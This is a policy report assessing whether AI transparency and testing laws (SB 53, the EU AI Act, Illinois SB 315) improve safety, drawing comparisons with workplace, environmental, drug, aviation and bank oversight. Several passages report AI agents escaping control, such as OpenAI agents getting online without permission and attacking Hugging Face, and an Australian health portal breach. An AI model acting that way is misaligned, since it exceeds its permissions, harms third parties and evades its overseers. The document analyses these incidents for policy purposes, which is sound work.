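Most companies disclosed the results of tests for dangerous capabilities and other risks, but often didn't describe their methods in enough detail for others to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. Without this information, the results are harder to trust, because a model that has seen the answers in training can look more capable than it is.

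The 17-point fall probably overstates the change. Wan and colleagues rewrote many of the questions for 2025 and added Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, which all scored low or middling. Every company prepared a report for the index in 2024, but six did not in 2025, including Anthropic and Mistral, so the researchers had to search for the information themselves. Companies that prepare their own reports score considerably higher.

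However, some of the fall was real. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs published figures for the computation and energy it used in training, but in 2025 it did not. OpenAI's score dropped by 14 points, Meta's by 29 and Mistral's by 37. The index is also a loose measure for catastrophic risk, because a developer can gain or lose many points on matters that have little to do with that risk, like data licensing.

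For the July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence available by 3 June. No company got higher than a C+.

| Company | Published a full safety framework | Grade, winter 2025 | Grade, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C | C |
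| Meta | Yes | D | D+ |
| Z.ai | No | D | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D− | D− |
| xAI | Yes | D | F |
| DeepSeek | No | D | F |
| Mistral | No | – | F |

The graders may not be neutral. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its reviewers share its concern. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises open-weight models, whose users can build in their own safety controls. The grades also depend on what companies choose to disclose. Four companies, including all three that failed, did not answer the institute's survey.

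### Models released before their safety reports

Annual scores don't show whether a report appeared in time to be useful. Developers usually describe a model's tests and risks in a document called a system card or model card, but several have published one late or released a model without one. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and its system card in August. In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before its model card. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 and published the model card in August.

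The first of these delays happened while the federal reporting duty was still in force, at least formally, and the others happened after it ended. But that duty never required public reports, so it can't explain the difference.

California's SB 53 requires a public report with each new frontier model. A developer covered by the law that repeated xAI's delay today would risk a penalty, which can reach $1 million per violation according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. Because the law's threshold is based on training computation, a developer can't avoid reporting just by saying its model is not at the frontier.

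### After the federal duty ended

The public cannot learn much about the effect of ending a reporting duty from President Trump's revocation of the 2023 order in January 2025, because companies had sent their reports under the order to the Commerce Department and the public never saw them. Nobody outside government can say how many companies reported, how much detail they gave or how much information officials lost.

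Public documents are a poor substitute. The two latest editions of the transparency index came before and after the revocation, but the order did not cover most of what the index measures. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), also states that "frontier labs are disclosing less". Stanford researchers help to produce both publications, so the report's statement may not be independent confirmation.

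Companies may be voluntarily telling the government more than before, since more of them have agreed to let CAISI test their models. They could be telling the public less at the same time, which would help national security testing but make it harder for outside researchers to check the results.

### What changed under the new laws

The large developers had started publishing safety frameworks well before SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, the state web page with the portal for reports under the law, says the major developers had already made this an industry practice, but that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". The page gives that shortfall as a reason for the law, not as an assessment of how companies have complied since.

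The law may still have improved the frameworks. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller versions as American and European deadlines approached. OpenAI provides the clearest link between a law and a document. According to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, OpenAI released a Frontier Governance Framework on the day the Illinois House passed SB 315 in May 2026, and expressly designed it to match the laws of California, New York and Illinois. OpenAI probably would not have written the document in that form without those laws.

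Longer frameworks were not necessarily more binding. The institute's reviewers complained that some had no numerical thresholds, no truly independent audit and no clear statement of who decides. OpenAI's senior leaders can overrule its internal safety group. xAI had no procedure linking a breached threshold to the decision to release a model. The Illinois law, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July, goes further than California's by requiring an annual independent audit, so an outsider will at least check whether the largest developers follow their frameworks.

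The duty to report incidents has given the public less information so far. California need not start publishing its annual, anonymised summaries of critical safety incidents until 1 January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips, so throughout the law's first year the state had no obligation to tell the public how many reports it received. Because the summaries will be anonymous, readers won't know which developers report readily and which report nothing. Developers send their summaries of risks from internal use to the state confidentially.

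There may be few reports anyway, because SB 53 doesn't require developers to report most escapes that injure nobody. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the law as a compromise. After Governor Newsom vetoed a stronger bill in 2024, the legislature passed one that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described as taking "a very light-touch approach". In September 2026, Newsom asked state agencies how to extend the reporting duty to a range of loss-of-control incidents, including ones like that summer's break-ins. The state published its recommendations for legislation on 18 November, according to Varona's *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (2026).

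The European duty has a similar weakness. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* examines two incidents involving OpenAI, one in May 2026 that affected RubyGems (a public library of software packages) and the June breach of the Australian health portal. OpenAI did not report the first to the EU's AI Office and has not said whether it reported the second. LawAI thinks legal uncertainty may be part of the reason, because the duty depends on how one reads a single definition. A company that wants to report as little as possible can choose the narrow reading until a regulator or court rejects it.

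Such disputes over wording are common. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state, European and voluntary regimes up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that governments increasingly agree on the broad outline but still disagree about key definitions and scope. In incident reporting, the definition largely determines what regulators learn. If it requires injury, it excludes an escape that causes none, which may be the most useful warning a regulator could get.

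The evidence on the EU's code of practice is also limited. The code is voluntary and shows developers one way to comply with the AI Act. Wan and colleagues found that signatories scored slightly higher for transparency than other companies, mostly because they said more about how people may use their models. But the researchers finished scoring before October 2025, within two months of the EU duties taking effect, so they mostly measured what companies were already doing. The code also directs much of the information to the AI Office, where a public index can't count it.

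Two think tanks with different outlooks have reached similar views of the new laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, which generally favours free markets, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. *Trust but Verify* (2026), by Ziosi and twelve co-authors led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as a critical first step.

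The Carnegie group puts more emphasis on what California should do next. In its account, the state trusts companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, while public bodies check the claims. This approach is meant to escape the evidence dilemma by producing the evidence that later laws will need. That work is unfinished, and Ziosi and her co-authors want California to build up its capacity to evaluate models, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

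Agreement between the two think tanks is a good sign for the law's political future but not evidence that the law has reduced risk. The Carnegie group also has ties to the people it writes about. One of its members has since joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives the reports, and an adviser to the project has moved to OpenAI. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, said in February that it was too soon to judge the law's effect, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). That remains mostly true until California publishes its first summaries.

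### Anthropic's pause pledge and the promised evaluators

A company can weaken its safety commitments while meeting every disclosure duty. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, once committed the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

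Anthropic's stated reason was that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because developers with weaker protections would continue and set the pace of development. Economic models of AI races give this argument some support. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm holds back only as long as its rival does, so a promise to stop regardless of what others do is hard to keep. But competitors are usually close behind, so a pledge that lapses whenever they are close would rarely apply.

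The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, which its reviewers called moving the goalposts. By the summer, Anthropic and OpenAI had each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing with others. Their proposals required well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, to stop at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. The proposals did not define what would trigger a pause or who would decide that it had ended.

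SB 53 did not prevent any of this, because a developer can rewrite its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification. Making promises enforceable may even encourage companies to promise less, since breaking a vague commitment is harder to prove. Anthropic changed its policy less than two months after the law took effect, which is consistent with that explanation but also with the company's own account, which cites growing competition.

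Anthropic showed restraint two months after dropping the pledge, when it withheld Mythos Preview from general release. Written policy is therefore an imperfect guide to conduct, because a company may hold back without having promised to and may also break or rewrite a promise.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to doing this whatever its rivals did, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment. Embedded evaluators could observe training and internal use, where most of the year's known escapes began, without waiting for a finished model or for an invitation after something went wrong.

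It is unclear whether evaluators have started work at either company. Their value will depend on who chooses them, what they may see and whether they can publish findings the company dislikes. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI worked under limits of this kind. CalMatters reported that six days after Amodei's essay appeared, Newsom told state agencies to recommend ways to require outside evaluators and independent verification of safety frameworks by law. A statute could set the terms of access, and a company could not withdraw from it when competition got tougher.

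### Separating the law from everything else

Even if all the documents were public, it would be hard to tell which changes the laws had caused. Between August 2025 and August 2026, the EU's duties began, SB 53 took effect, Illinois passed its law and the Commission gained its enforcement powers. Over the same year, models became much better at hacking and several companies disclosed serious incidents. A developer that wrote a longer framework in May 2026 could have been responding to any of these.

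The safety index also covers only five American-owned developers. Between the two editions, one developer's grade rose, two fell and two stayed the same, so a reversal at a single company would change the overall pattern. The institute also added two indicators on current harms in the later edition, which may explain part of any change in grade.

Companies that join voluntary schemes differ from those that stay out. The first seven companies to sign the White House commitments averaged 69% in Wang and colleagues' study, while the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence before the scoring, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments already suited the early signatories' business better. Such differences also complicate comparisons between companies that signed the EU's code and those that didn't. The safety index counts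 signing the code as one of its indicators, so part of the link between signing and a good grade is automatic.

As with incidents, disclosure has no good comparison group, because the same companies sell in strict and lenient markets and have little reason to write a second, thinner framework for the lenient ones. Strict rules at home also don't guarantee a good grade, since Mistral is based in the EU and came last in the safety index.

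Researchers could get better evidence from existing documents by scoring the reports a company published on its models in 2025 and 2026 against one fixed set of questions. Some questions would cover matters that SB 53 requires companies to disclose, such as assessments of catastrophic risk, and others would cover matters it does not, such as the sources of training data. If disclosure improved only on the required matters, the law would be the most likely cause. If it improved or worsened on both, something else probably explains the change. This comparison would not show whether the models had become safer.

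### Open companies and safe models

OpenAI came first in Wang and colleagues' study and led the safety index for risk assessment. The institute stopped collecting evidence for the index on 3 June 2026. OpenAI's agents had got onto the internet without permission by 26 May, and they attacked Hugging Face six weeks after the cut-off. The graders relied on public documents and a survey, while the people who best understood the warning signs worked inside OpenAI.

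Disclosure can improve safety indirectly. Customers may avoid a developer with alarming results, researchers may find a mistake in a test, and a regulator may discover that a company broke its own rules. Each requires somebody to read the disclosure, understand it and have some power over the company.

A report also can't contain more than the company knows. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that the state laws require developers to report safety incidents but don't specify how the incidents must be investigated or what evidence developers must keep. A developer could file its report on time, routinely delete the agents' logs and leave investigators unable to find out why the incident happened.

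## Evidence from inspection and licensing in other industries

No two groups of similar AI companies work under different rules, so nobody can directly measure what a testing mandate would change. Other industries allow better comparisons. Regulators have chosen workplaces to inspect at random, and researchers have randomly assigned auditors to factories. Drug approval, aircraft certification and bank supervision offer weaker evidence, but they show what drawbacks strict regimes can have and how they can fail.

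### Workplace inspections

From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety regulator randomly chose some firms in dangerous industries for inspection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar ones it had not inspected. Relative to the comparison group, the inspected firms' injuries fell by 9.4% and the cost of those injuries fell by 26%. The 95% intervals, converted from what appear to be logarithmic units, run from about 2% to 16% for injuries and from 8% to 40% for their cost. Inspected firms had no detectable loss of jobs or sales. By 2006, 4.4% of them had gone out of business, compared with 5.6% of the others.

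Levine (2012) exaggerated slightly when he told Congress that the team had analysed the inspections as scientists analyse a clinical trial. The researchers didn't know which firms had been in the lottery but weren't selected, so they built a comparison group by matching firms on industry, region and size. A Department of Labor review of the paper therefore classed the design as nonexperimental and rated the evidence as moderate.

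The same team then studied a federal programme with better lottery records, run by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), that targets workplaces with high injury rates. According to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the foundation that supported the work, the lottery covered 13,251 workplaces. Those chosen for inspection had 3% fewer serious injuries over about four years, a result just short of statistical significance. This understates the effect of an inspection, because OSHA never inspected about a fifth of the chosen workplaces and later inspected about a quarter of the others. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) estimates that one inspection reduces serious injuries by 9% over five years.

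Other studies of the same programme have had mixed results. The Department of Labor's *Evaluation of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's Site-Specific Targeting Program* (2016) found no statistically significant effect. Li and Singleton (2017), in *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, compared workplaces just above and just below the injury rate that triggered an inspection. They estimated a 20% fall in injuries serious enough to affect someone's work, but only in the following year. They also note that the 2016 evaluation used injury data collected in a single year, 2007, and that they too find no effect for that year using their own method.

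| Study | Comparison | Estimated change in injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Levine and colleagues | 409 inspected California firms and 409 matched ones | 9.4% fewer |
| Arnold Ventures | Federal lottery, all those chosen and not chosen | 3% fewer serious injuries |
| Johnson and colleagues | Federal lottery, effect of one inspection | 9% fewer serious injuries over five years |
| Department of Labor (2016) | Federal lottery and injury-rate cut-off | No significant effect |
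| Li and Singleton | Federal injury-rate cut-off | 20% fewer in the next year, then no effect |

Inspections therefore probably prevent injuries, though the effect is modest and its size uncertain. Johnson and colleagues estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by targeting the workplaces where inspections would prevent the most.

In the California study, Levine and his co-authors counted injuries using injured workers' insurance claims instead of the logs that firms keep for the regulator. Inspectors often find those logs incomplete and order firms to keep fuller ones, so an inspection can appear to cause injuries. After OSHA fined a few large plants heavily for poor records in the late 1980s, the injury rates that very large manufacturing plants reported more than doubled. AI regulators have no second source comparable to the insurance claims for how often agents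 escape.

Levine gave Congress a similar warning about voluntary schemes. Firms in OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs have far fewer injuries than their industries' averages, but they must have a below-average injury rate to join and stay. Even if the programme did nothing, firms that had a lucky year or two would qualify, so members would seem to have improved.

### Auditors in Gujarat

Several AI laws and bills rely on private auditors. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested how much it matters who hires them. Since 1996, Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by a certified firm, which the plant chooses and pays. The rules were strict on paper. Auditors needed relevant degrees and had to be recertified every two years. They could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and they could lose their certification for a false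 report. A plant that submitted no audit could lose its water and electricity. But plants often paid less for an audit than it would have cost to take the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, randomly put half of 473 plants under a new arrangement with four changes:

- Plants had to use an auditor assigned to them at random.
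- Auditors received a flat fee from a central pool, set high enough to cover the work.
- An independent agency repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without notice.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how accurate their readings were.

Under the old arrangement, 29% of audits falsely reported pollution as below the legal limit. According to a research summary by Duflo and colleagues, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, when 59% actually did. Under the new arrangement, false reports of compliance fell by 80%. Auditors who worked under both arrangements at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

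Average pollution at the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants. Duflo and colleagues think this is because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, and these plants now expected the regulator to find out.

The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show which mattered most, and Duflo and colleagues caution that the results may not apply elsewhere. But it does show that qualifications, rotation and the threat of losing a licence were not enough, since Gujarat already had all three. The FRONTIER Act would license the organisations that verify the largest developers' precautions but let each developer hire its own verifier. Congress could instead have a public body assign verifiers, who would be paid from a common fund. This would be simple to run for a few large companies.

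Repeating the auditors' work would be harder because it would take a second team with the skill and access to assess a frontier model. A second pollution reading a week or two later gives a fair idea of whether the first was true, but two competent, honest AI teams can reach different results, as OpenAI and AISI did with GPT-6 Astra. Paying AI auditors for accuracy would require an agreed right answer, which testers rarely have.

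Simply inspecting more often achieved much less. In another experiment with an Indian environmental regulator, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, doubled the inspection rate at some plants and required that the extra visits be random. Compliance rose only slightly. The regulator normally visited half the plants less than once a year and the ones it expected to be dirtiest up to ten times a year. In the paper's simulations, visits the regulator targeted itself cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits. This is a reason to let an AI testing body decide which models to examine most closely, instead of requiring the same examination of every model.

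### The chemical industry's voluntary code

The nearest precedent for AI companies' voluntary commitments may be Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's code for health, safety and the environment. The industry adopted it in the late 1980s, after a 1984 gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The main trade association required its members to sign up, but it did not punish those that ignored the code, and no outsider checked whether members followed it.

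*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared the emissions of members and non-members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary code. Members did not improve faster than non-members, and may have improved more slowly. Some companies seem to have used the code to share in a better reputation without doing what it required. King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation "is difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions".

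Companies chose whether to belong to the association, so the comparison could reflect other differences between members and non-members. In two papers from 2013, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for this. They found that membership raised plants' toxic air pollution relative to similar plants but made accidents less likely. A company pays for much of the damage when its plant explodes, while its neighbours bear most of the harm from its emissions. If that explains the difference, voluntary schemes work best on dangers that threaten the company itself. A frontier developer has more reason to prevent the theft of its model than to prevent harm that falls mainly on strangers.

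By 2002 the industry had replaced its old codes with a new management system and a security programme with third-party checks, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King says in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that successful programmes have impartial checks and some outside pressure on members, such as the threat of government regulation. The White House Accord provides for an external auditor but sets no penalty for a company that ignores the auditor. Developers may still take the accord seriously if they think Congress will act if they don't.

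### The costs of approving drugs

Critics of light-touch AI rules often cite drug approval as a model. Its best-known success, keeping the sedative thalidomide off the American market, came before the modern system existed. Under a 1938 law, a company had to submit evidence that a new drug was safe, and could sell it unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected in time. From 1960, an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly judged the evidence for thalidomide incomplete. The drug caused severe birth defects in around 10,000 children, mostly in countries that had allowed its sale.

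Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer for thalidomide, had the expertise to doubt the evidence for the drug's safety and the power to delay its approval. But the manufacturer had already sent samples to more than a thousand American doctors for trials, which didn't require FDA approval, and some American children were harmed. A rule requiring approval before an AI model is released would leave a similar gap if it didn't cover the developer's internal use of the model.

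In 1962 Congress began requiring companies to prove that a new drug was effective, not just safe, and to wait for the FDA's explicit approval before selling it. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, calculated that the cost of complying had markedly reduced the number of new drugs. He found that patients lost far more from useful drugs never appearing than they saved by not buying useless ones, and that the net effect was like a tax of 5% to 10% on all drug purchases.

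McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) soon challenged this in a comment on the paper in the same journal. One difficulty is that new drugs might have become rarer even without the law, perhaps because chemists had already made the easiest discoveries. British drug companies provide a rough check because they faced the same scientific problems under looser rules. Their research productivity also fell in the 1960s, but by less than that of American companies, so the law probably explains part of the American decline.

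Policymakers gave such studies an "exceedingly chilly reception," according to a 1977 essay in the Cato Institute's archive. Officials had an obvious reason for caution, because the public can see the victims of a bad drug, while patients who would have benefited from a drug that nobody developed usually never know it. An AI regulator would face the same pressure to delay, and the harm from needless delay would be just as hard to see.

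Peltzman's estimate doesn't transfer directly to an approval requirement meant to prevent AI catastrophes. He measured what happened when Congress tightened an existing approval requirement, largely by demanding proof that drugs worked. Nobody proposes that AI developers prove their models useful before release. His main comparison also concerns wasted money, not the chance of a disaster. His method, which counts the good that a delayed product would have done, does carry over.

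### Approval under deadline

A regulator can shorten delays by promising quick decisions, but rushing may make its reviews worse. In 1992 drug companies agreed to pay fees to the FDA in return for faster reviews. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. By 2008 the agency was promising to decide on 90% of applications within 10 months, or six months for priority drugs.

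In a 2008 study of drugs approved between 1993 and 2005, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that 14% of those approved shortly before a deadline later had severe safety problems, compared with 3% of the rest. They counted a problem as severe if the FDA required its strongest warning label or the drug left the market. The FDA found mistakes in the data. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that Carpenter conceded some of them, accused the agency of missing warnings itself, and published corrected figures of 15% of 88 drugs against 5% of 226. Those percentages represent about 13 and 11 drugs, so reclassifying a few warnings can change the result noticeably.

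Carpenter and other colleagues returned to the question in 2012 with similar findings. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that the later analysis contained clear errors and left out obvious differences between the drugs. With cleaner data, they found no robust or statistically significant link. Nardinelli was an FDA economist and so had a stake in the question, but the objection is reasonable. A drug with a worrying safety record takes longer to review, and is therefore more likely to win approval close to a deadline even if nobody rushes.

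The evidence that deadlines made drugs less safe is therefore weak. The arrangement still raises a concern about independence, because company fees paid for about half of the $680 million that the FDA planned to spend on new drug reviews in 2008. Fees could also pay for scarce AI testers, but a regulator that needs the companies' money and has promised them quick reviews would struggle to ask for more time.

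### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017, which was required before the plane could enter service. Two of the aircraft then crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down.

American law let the FAA delegate much of its checking to Boeing's own employees, who knew the aircraft better than FAA officials did. Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development, and the FAA staff who needed to know about the change did not fully understand it. In 2020 the House transportation committee concluded that Boeing had withheld crucial information and that the FAA's oversight was grossly insufficient. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided how much training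 pilots needed.

The FAA was also slow to act on what it did know. After the first crash, its own analysts estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The agency warned pilots and let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair. It grounded the aircraft only after the second crash, when most other countries had already done so.

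Opponents of mandates can fairly cite the case as an example of false assurance, since airlines and passengers trusted a certificate that was based largely on the manufacturer's own work. But it isn't a good argument for abolishing certification, because commercial flying under the same system is very safe. Congress responded by tightening the rules for delegating certification work to manufacturers, while still allowing it.

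An AI regulator would find it even harder to avoid delegating, because developers have the models, the computing power and most of the people who know how to test the models. Relying on a developer's staff can sometimes produce the better answer. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra had reached its "Critical" level, while an outside company's assessment was less strict. But officials who rely on developers may lose the ability to notice when a developer's assessment is the worse one.

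### British banks before 2008

British financial regulation before the 2008 crisis was often described as "light touch". Banks were still legally required to have a licence and hold minimum amounts of capital. They answered to the Financial Services Authority (FSA), which could intervene in how they ran their business but supervised them lightly.

Adair Turner became chairman of the FSA in September 2008, during the financial crisis, and in March 2009 he published his review of what had gone wrong. The Turner Review describes a supervisory approach based on the beliefs that markets mostly correct themselves and that a bank's own managers are best placed to judge its risks. Supervisors therefore focused on whether banks had proper systems and procedures, and seldom challenged their strategies. Northern Rock, a mortgage lender, collapsed in 2007 when it could no longer borrow short-term from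 financial markets. Checking its procedures would not have revealed the danger of relying so heavily on that borrowing.

Turner recommended more intrusive supervision by better-qualified staff, along with much higher capital requirements. The case is relevant to AI because officials who check only whether a developer followed its safety framework could approve a company whose framework overlooks the main danger.

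The crisis is weaker evidence that a light touch caused the failures. Banks also collapsed in the United States and Germany, where supervision worked differently, and the Turner Review blames international capital rules and global economic conditions as well. A stricter FSA might have restrained Northern Rock without preventing the wider crisis. Its officials might also have shared the general belief that the new financial products made banks safer, in which case more inspections would have spread that mistake.

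### Independence, competence and power to act

Nearly all these cases, including several of the failures, involved a legal duty. Outcomes depended at least as much on who did the checking, what they could see and whether anyone used the available powers.

| Case | Independence of the checker | Ability to see the danger | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old arrangement | Plants chose and paid auditors | Good, but auditors often didn't measure | Strong, but the regulator distrusted the audits |
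| Gujarat, new arrangement | Random assignment and central pay | Good, with repeat readings | Strong, and polluters responded |
| Responsible Care, early years | No outside checker | Little | No penalties |
| Thalidomide in the US | Government reviewer | Good | Strong, and the FDA used it |
| 737 MAX | Boeing employees did much of the work | Poor, partly because Boeing withheld information | Strong, but the FAA used it late |
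| British banks | Government supervisors | Poor, with a focus on procedures | Strong, but the FSA seldom used it |

In the formula, a compromised or unskilled checker lowers *d*, the chance of detection, and an unused power lowers *a*, the chance that detection leads to protection. Proposals for AI mandates differ on both points. Illinois requires an annual independent audit but gives the auditor no power over a release. The European Commission can order a model off the market, but it must build the expertise to know when to do so.

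### How far the comparison holds for AI

The best studies concern harms that happen often. Injuries are common enough that researchers could detect a change of less than 10% by comparing 409 inspected firms with 409 others, and they can measure a factory's emissions on any ordinary day. Catastrophes are too rare to study this way. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1% a year under voluntary rules and 0.5% under a mandate. Over 11 years, the length of the California study, the chance of seeing no catastrophe would be about 90% under voluntary rules and 95% under the mandate. A period without catastrophes would therefore provide almost no evidence about which approach was better, even though the mandate had halved the risk.

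Regulators would therefore have to study more common warning signs, such as agents that get online without permission. Aviation authorities already learn from near misses. This approach works only if reducing minor incidents also reduces major ones, and nobody has established that for AI. Responsible Care is a reason for doubt, since the programme seems to have had opposite effects on accidents and pollution.

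AI tests also go out of date much faster than the methods inspectors use elsewhere. AISI expected its Zero Energy range to be too hard for the models of 2026, for example, but it was not. A limit on particulates, however, can stay useful for decades, as can an inspector's knowledge of unguarded machinery. Delay may do less harm for AI than for drugs in one respect, because a review of a month or two is short compared with the years a drug takes to reach patients. But a month or two is a large share of the few months for which a leading AI model stays ahead.

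There are too few frontier developers to repeat the lotteries among companies held in California and Gujarat. A government could instead pick training runs or models at random and send outside testers to them without notice. Comparing the testers' findings with the developers' own reports would show how much developers miss or leave out, as the repeat readings did in Gujarat. Such tests would require a right of access to models before release, which no American or British testing body now has.

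## What experts, forecasters and laboratory staff say

Because there has been no trial of a testing mandate, researchers have asked experts and experienced forecasters for their judgement. Some staff at the leading companies have volunteered theirs. Apparently nobody has published an estimate of how much a testing or reporting law would reduce the chance of a catastrophe. The closest substitute is a set of forecasts about epidemics.

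### The chance of a human-caused epidemic

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict, questioned 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. It asked how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028, and how the answer would change if AI became more capable or if certain safeguards were in place. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* gives these medians for the experts:

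| Condition | Chance in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test about troubleshooting experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and on DNA orders | 0.4% |

Of the 46 experts, 27 knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had a doctorate. FRI recruited some of them from workshops on AI and biosecurity, whose participants probably take the danger more seriously than other biologists do. But the generalists, whom FRI chose for their success in forecasting tournaments, gave similar answers about more capable AI.

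The last row assumes that AI companies keep their frontier models' weights private and protect the models against jailbreaks, and that major economies require makers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. These safeguards reduce the risk added by the influenza scenario from 0.95 percentage points to 0.1, a cut of about nine-tenths. That figure is rough, because subtracting one group's median from another's doesn't give the change that a typical expert expected.

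None of these safeguards is a duty to test AI models or report the results. Testing could contribute indirectly, since developers need tests to learn whether their protections against jailbreaks work. But screening DNA orders requires no knowledge of any AI model, and it could also stop someone who had used an openly downloadable one. The 0.4% figure is for all the safeguards combined, so it doesn't show how much protecting models would contribute, let alone testing them. The forecast supports Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for controls on dangerous materials about as well as it supports regulating developers, though they would object to keeping weights private.

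One of the conditions came true within months. FRI and SecureBio, a biosecurity group, found that OpenAI's o3 model matched top virologists on the troubleshooting test in April 2025. Most participants had not expected this until after 2030. Taken literally, the experts' answers would then imply a risk of about 1.5% for 2028.

A later panel gave a much lower estimate. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. They asked about a slightly broader event, which included outbreaks that cost at least $1 trillion, and the median estimate for 2028 was again 0.3%. The panels had different members, so their estimates are only loosely comparable, but the experts in the first study may have overestimated how much a single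 test result would change their minds.

The later survey also shows how widely such forecasts vary. A quarter of the forecasters gave a chance of 0.005% or less, and a quarter gave 1% or more, which is at least 200 times as high.

Small percentages matter here because epidemics can kill so many people. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, models attacks by lone terrorists. It assumes that AI adds 10 percentage points to the share of science and engineering undergraduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza, and that AI also helps with planning an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic from such an attack might then rise from 0.1% to 0.6%, an increase that the report equates to about 10,000 expected deaths a year. That implies roughly 2 million deaths per epidemic. The report is not an independent check on FRI's numbers,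 since FRI helped run a forecasting survey for it.

### How well the forecasters have done

Parry and colleagues could compare some of their panel's predictions with a result. They asked all 77 forecasters how many people in the 2025 trial with novices would complete the three core laboratory tasks.

| Median forecast | With the internet only | With the internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
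| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

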